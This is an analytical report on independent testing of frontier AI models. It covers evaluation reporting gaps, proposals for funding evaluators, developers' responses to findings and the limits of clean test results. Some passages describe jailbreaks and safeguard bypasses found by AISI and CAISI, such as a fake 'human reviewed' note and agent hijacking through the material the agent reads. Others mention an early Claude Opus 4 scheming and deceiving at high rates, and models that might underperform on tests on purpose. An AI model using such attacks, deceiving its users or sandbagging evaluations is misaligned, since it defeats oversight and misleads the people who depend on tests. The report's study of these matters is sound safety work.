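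In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were each partly met by at least one report, so each company could have improved by copying the others. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of them on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. One of those comparisons is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test.

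OpenAI's report used the easier version of the same test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the harder version, in which they have to find every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The outside run revealed an increase in a dangerous ability that OpenAI's own scores did not show. OpenAI was not being deceptive, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the report came out.

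The check is limited because Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM and chose three reports that were already among the most detailed. But they sent their judgments to the companies and considered the objections. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time. Still, in its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asked outside evaluators to disclose their tools, budget and harness, which includes some of the same detail about elicitation that its own o3 report had left incomplete a year earlier.

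### Conclusions that don't follow from the scores

A report could meet every criterion about questions and scoring and still not justify its conclusion. The o3 report said OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four biology tests with results and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put the model just below the danger threshold rather than above it.

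OpenAI's reasoning about hacking had the same gap. The company ruled out dangerous ability partly because its models did not succeed often enough on professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what success rate would have been enough. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it combined the results, or which of them led it to conclude that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 was not.

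Weak elicitation can make this worse. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.21 and the next model at 0.24. METR had scored the older model at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's scores could have badly underestimated both models. Google DeepMind raised one of its own scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts.

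One reasonable reply is that a company may weigh many kinds of evidence together, and a fixed threshold could force it to ignore an obvious flaw in a test. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative list of results that would have raised concern, which the company could later revise. Another is that benchmarks exaggerate danger, because their questions are short and self-contained while a real project requires someone to keep track of a great deal over weeks or months. A model could beat experts on a test and still be of limited use to a terrorist. That may well be true, but a company that relies on this argument should write it down so that outsiders can challenge it.

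Companies may also withhold details of their elicitation work because publishing them could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies give the details to an independent third party, which could then confirm publicly that the work followed good practice. The value of that confirmation would depend on who pays the third party.

### Proposals for paying and checking evaluators

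With pooled funding, several developers, governments and donors would support an evaluator, and no company would have a seat on its board. A harsh report can put an evaluator out of business if one company provides all its income, but an evaluator funded equally by ten contributors would lose only a tenth if one withdrew. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a fairly deep audit at $1 million or more, which is little for a leading developer. But a broad pool is hard to build, as Epoch AI's dependence on one donor shows. Contributors might also share an interest in mild reports, so a compulsory levy would protect the evaluator better than contributions that companies can withdraw.

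Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists relies instead on federally funded research centres, whose agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would assess the models and leave the final decision to cleared agencies, as already happens when the US government approves cloud services. This would provide a check on the NSA's judgment. But the centres already work for the agencies they would be checking, which Liu considers an advantage. They would be independent of OpenAI but much less independent of the Pentagon, and the proposal doesn't guarantee that the public would see their results.

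Accreditation deals with the evaluators rather than their funders. The EU's Code of Practice already requires "qualified" independent evaluators, and an accrediting body could decide who qualifies. Financial auditing is a precedent, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. After several corporate scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors' work, funded mostly by mandatory fees on listed companies. An equivalent for AI could refuse to accredit anyone who signs away the right to publish. It would also have to avoid shutting out newcomers, since there are few evaluators and the established ones would probably help write the rules.

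Auditors could also take over measuring the benchmark scores in launch announcements, which are hard to compare because the methods keep changing. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 with Claude 4. It averaged scores over 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7.

Under this proposal, a developer would give an auditor a nearly final model at least a week before launch, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results on launch day. The auditor could run each test twice, once in a common harness and once in the developer's. ARC Prize already does something like this after release. However, a week is short for long agent tasks, and a faulty common harness would distort every company's score. If developers still chose which benchmarks to submit to, they could keep leaving out the ones they did badly on, so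 the auditor would need a fixed list of benchmarks.

AI developers have little reason to volunteer for independent testing while everyone reports their own scores. Carmakers were similarly reluctant about Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. They protested that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is still voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Governments and large companies could create a similar incentive by refusing to sign big AI contracts without independent scores.

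## What developers and governments do with the findings

Publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. On 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* through the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The study looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on such findings. For 86% of the findings it classed as significant risks, it found no adequate public response from the company.

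### How the Belfer study counted responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, but many didn't require a response from a particular company. The researchers therefore selected 211 findings that were adverse, came from empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard as defined in frontier developers' published safety frameworks. Using the developers' own definitions makes the result harder for the industry to dismiss.

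Of the 211 findings, 179 met further criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if it was in proportion to the risk and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly credited the outside finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had a mitigation that met these conditions.

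Governments did little more with the findings. The study documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Fixes that the study couldn't count

A company that repaired a flaw the same afternoon and told nobody would count as not having responded. So would one that announced the repair without mentioning who had found the flaw. Suppose companies respond properly to a share r of the findings, and document a share d of those responses with credit to the evaluator. The study measures only the product of the two:

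r × d = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

If companies always gave credit when they responded to a finding, they responded to 14% of the findings. If they gave credit half the time, they responded to 28%, and if a quarter of the time, 56%. The true response rate is therefore at least 14%, but the study can't rule out 100%. The researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

A value of d as low as 14% would be surprising. Software companies routinely credit outsiders who report security flaws, and a developer that has fixed a dangerous fault normally wants people to know. But describing the fix can help attackers look for similar faults, and it gives lawyers a written admission that the fault existed.

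Studying published reports probably makes companies look worse than they are, because the findings they handled best are among the most likely to be missing. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that some outside findings become public only in the company's own summary. A weakness that the developer fixed before launch may get one sentence in such a summary, or none.

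Other features of the study could make the companies look better than they should. The study counts a documented mitigation as a response whether or not anyone has checked that it works, and it doesn't count findings that a developer didn't publish against that developer. How much response is proportionate is also a matter of judgement, so another team would probably get a somewhat different figure than 86%.

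### Weaknesses that developers fixed

Two announcements from 12 September 2025 describe the best-documented repairs: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

| Tester | System | Weakness | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation | Changed the product's configuration |
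| AISI | The same safeguards | A set of universal jailbreaks against the monitors | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks |
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | Two software flaws that an attacker could combine with a hijacking of the agent | Fixed them within one business day |
| CAISI and AISI | Anthropic's classifiers, which detect jailbreaks | A false note claiming that a human had reviewed the text | Patched the flaw |
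| CAISI and AISI | The same classifiers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |

AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI handled more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports this way. By the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but they took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. Unlike a real attacker, AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test.

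CAISI first thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through the material it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI had early access to the product but did this testing after release, so the quick repair protected existing customers and didn't change the launch.

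Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers, which they tested on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic reports that they found weaknesses before and after release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says when it made each fix, so it isn't clear how many came before a launch. Some probably did, since AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's prototypes.

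Both companies were describing their own efforts, but the testers have endorsed the accounts. NIST says CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, and AISI says it worked with the developers to find and fix weaknesses.

British officials have given only a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities AISI's testing has found in AI models. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had found a large number, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science department's annual report for their figure of dozens found before release.

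The annual report, DSIT (2026), tracks only one indicator for trustworthy technology, the share of adults who report seeing harmful content online. This doesn't measure what developers do with AISI's findings. Finding dozens of vulnerabilities also doesn't mean that dozens were fixed.

All the repairs in the table concern safeguards or ordinary software security, where a tester can hand over a working attack and the developer can block it. There is no such patch for a model that is good at planning pathogen experiments or that deceives its users. The developer may have to retrain the model, restrict who can use it or accept the risk. If many of the Belfer study's 179 findings are about problems like these, that would explain part of the 86%, but it would not make the figure reassuring.

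### Releases stopped or changed

There appears to be no public case in which a developer delayed or cancelled a release because of an outside evaluator's test. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says the institute's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it names no such decision.

The nearest case is from May 2025, when Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 included Apollo Research's advice not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic released a later version and wrote that it had largely fixed the problem. Its own tests had found similar behaviour, so it might well have addressed the problem without Apollo's advice.

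Developers have also restricted models when it was unclear whether an outside test was the reason. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale largely because of its hacking ability, but it had both its own test results and AISI's, so it is unclear whether AISI's affected the decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

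An outside finding got a model withdrawn after release. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

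Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* disputes that the finding justified the directive. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific program's code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without any special technique. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had a great deal to lose and may have played down the problem, but a company can hardly fix a fault that the government hasn't described.

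The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

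This is a rare public case in which an outsider found a weakness, the developer changed the product and a government body tested the change. It isn't quite third-party evaluation, because Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models. For the same reason, it may not be the one binding action in the Belfer study, which drew on reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

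The order was also an awkward use of export controls, which restrict a technology by users' nationality and have little to do with whether its safeguards work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of these controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process based on technical facts.

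### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that companies would respond more consistently if AI had similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remedy, verification and follow-up. Brundage and colleagues judge that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Such mechanisms can differ greatly, as American rules for drugs, aviation and auditing show.

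A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. If the agency finds an application inadequate, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company must address them all and resubmit, or give up. It has a strong incentive to respond because the drug stays off the market in the meantime.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can't order changes. But when it sends a safety recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt the recommendation and, if not, why. The aviation regulator has a stronger power, the airworthiness directive, which legally requires aircraft owners to correct an unsafe fault.

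In auditing, publication works as the penalty for not fixing problems. If inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board criticise an audit firm's quality controls, the board keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't dealt with it by then.

The crash investigators are probably the best model for AISI, which also has expertise but no power to compel. Requiring developers to answer its findings in writing would be a much smaller step than letting it block releases, and would remove most of the doubt about silent fixes. The auditing rule would suit findings that could help attackers, although 12 months is far too long when developers replace their models within a few months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also says that publishing recommendations and the developer's responses supports accountability. A contract that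 let the developer veto publication would remove that support.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the United States, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors have also set a January date for board reviews. These reviews would be a good occasion for companies to respond to their auditors, but a private response wouldn't help outsiders.

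The comparison is weakest on what counts as serious. Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed a draft scale. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government treated something Anthropic considered trivial as a threat to national security. A legal duty to respond in proportion to risk would lead to the same dispute every time unless the two sides had agreed on a scale beforehand.

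### What a clean result can support

Drug-style approval would also require a regulator to decide what it means for a model to pass a test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that it means little. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because evaluators have no principled way to know when they have seen the model's best performance.

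On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Another team then built a better harness, Project Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when given several. A regulator who had approved the model on the basis of the 5% score would have badly underestimated what it could do. Evaluators have since become better at drawing out what models can do, but the problem remains. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

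Repeating a test doesn't solve this. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 100 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3%. An attacker who succeeded 3% of the time would need only about 33 attempts on average to succeed once. The limit also applies only to the tasks and harness the evaluator used, so it wouldn't have revealed the effect of Project Naptime.

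To assess misuse by people, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, not find the true upper limit of its capabilities. Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning give them an advantage. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle. It is realistic against amateurs but much less so against a state with its own experts. The advantage disappears if the developer releases the weights or someone steals them.

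The argument is stronger for an AI system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had found or deliberately underperform during the test. Evaluators can use further training to bring out a hidden skill only if they have examples to train on, and they have none for a kind of attack that no human has invented.

Developers' safety frameworks try to allow for this with a safety buffer. Evaluators look for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and the developer acts when they appear. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous abilities may follow sooner than expected, or appear at the same time. On AISI's simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 gave some warning by getting about halfway through the attack. Mythos Preview completed it about two months later, which left little time to prepare defences.

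Still, a clean result has some value, which depends on how likely the test was to find the danger. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has a dangerous ability, and s the probability that the test would reveal it. After a clean result, the remaining probability is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

If q is 20% and s is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If s is 50%, the probability is still 11%. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is in effect that nobody knows s. Evaluators could estimate s by testing models trained to hide a known skill, although a model that learned to hide an ability by itself might be harder to catch.

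*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and how to make it safe, caution requires companies to prove that their models are safe. It objects that evaluation regimes instead leave outsiders to prove that the models are dangerous. This fairly describes American and British practice, where a developer can release a model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. But evaluators didn't create that default, and abolishing them would leave the public with only the developer's own tests. Legislators could keep the evaluators and still require developers to prove that their models are safe.

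An approval could also cover only what the evaluators tested, instead of certifying that the model is safe. It could list the abilities tested, the kind of attacker, the harness and the budget, and it could lapse when better elicitation methods appear. Drug regulators face a similar limit, because a trial with a few thousand patients can miss a rare side effect. They keep collecting reports after approval and can withdraw the drug.

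Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. It therefore monitored the model's use and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study any attack that got through.
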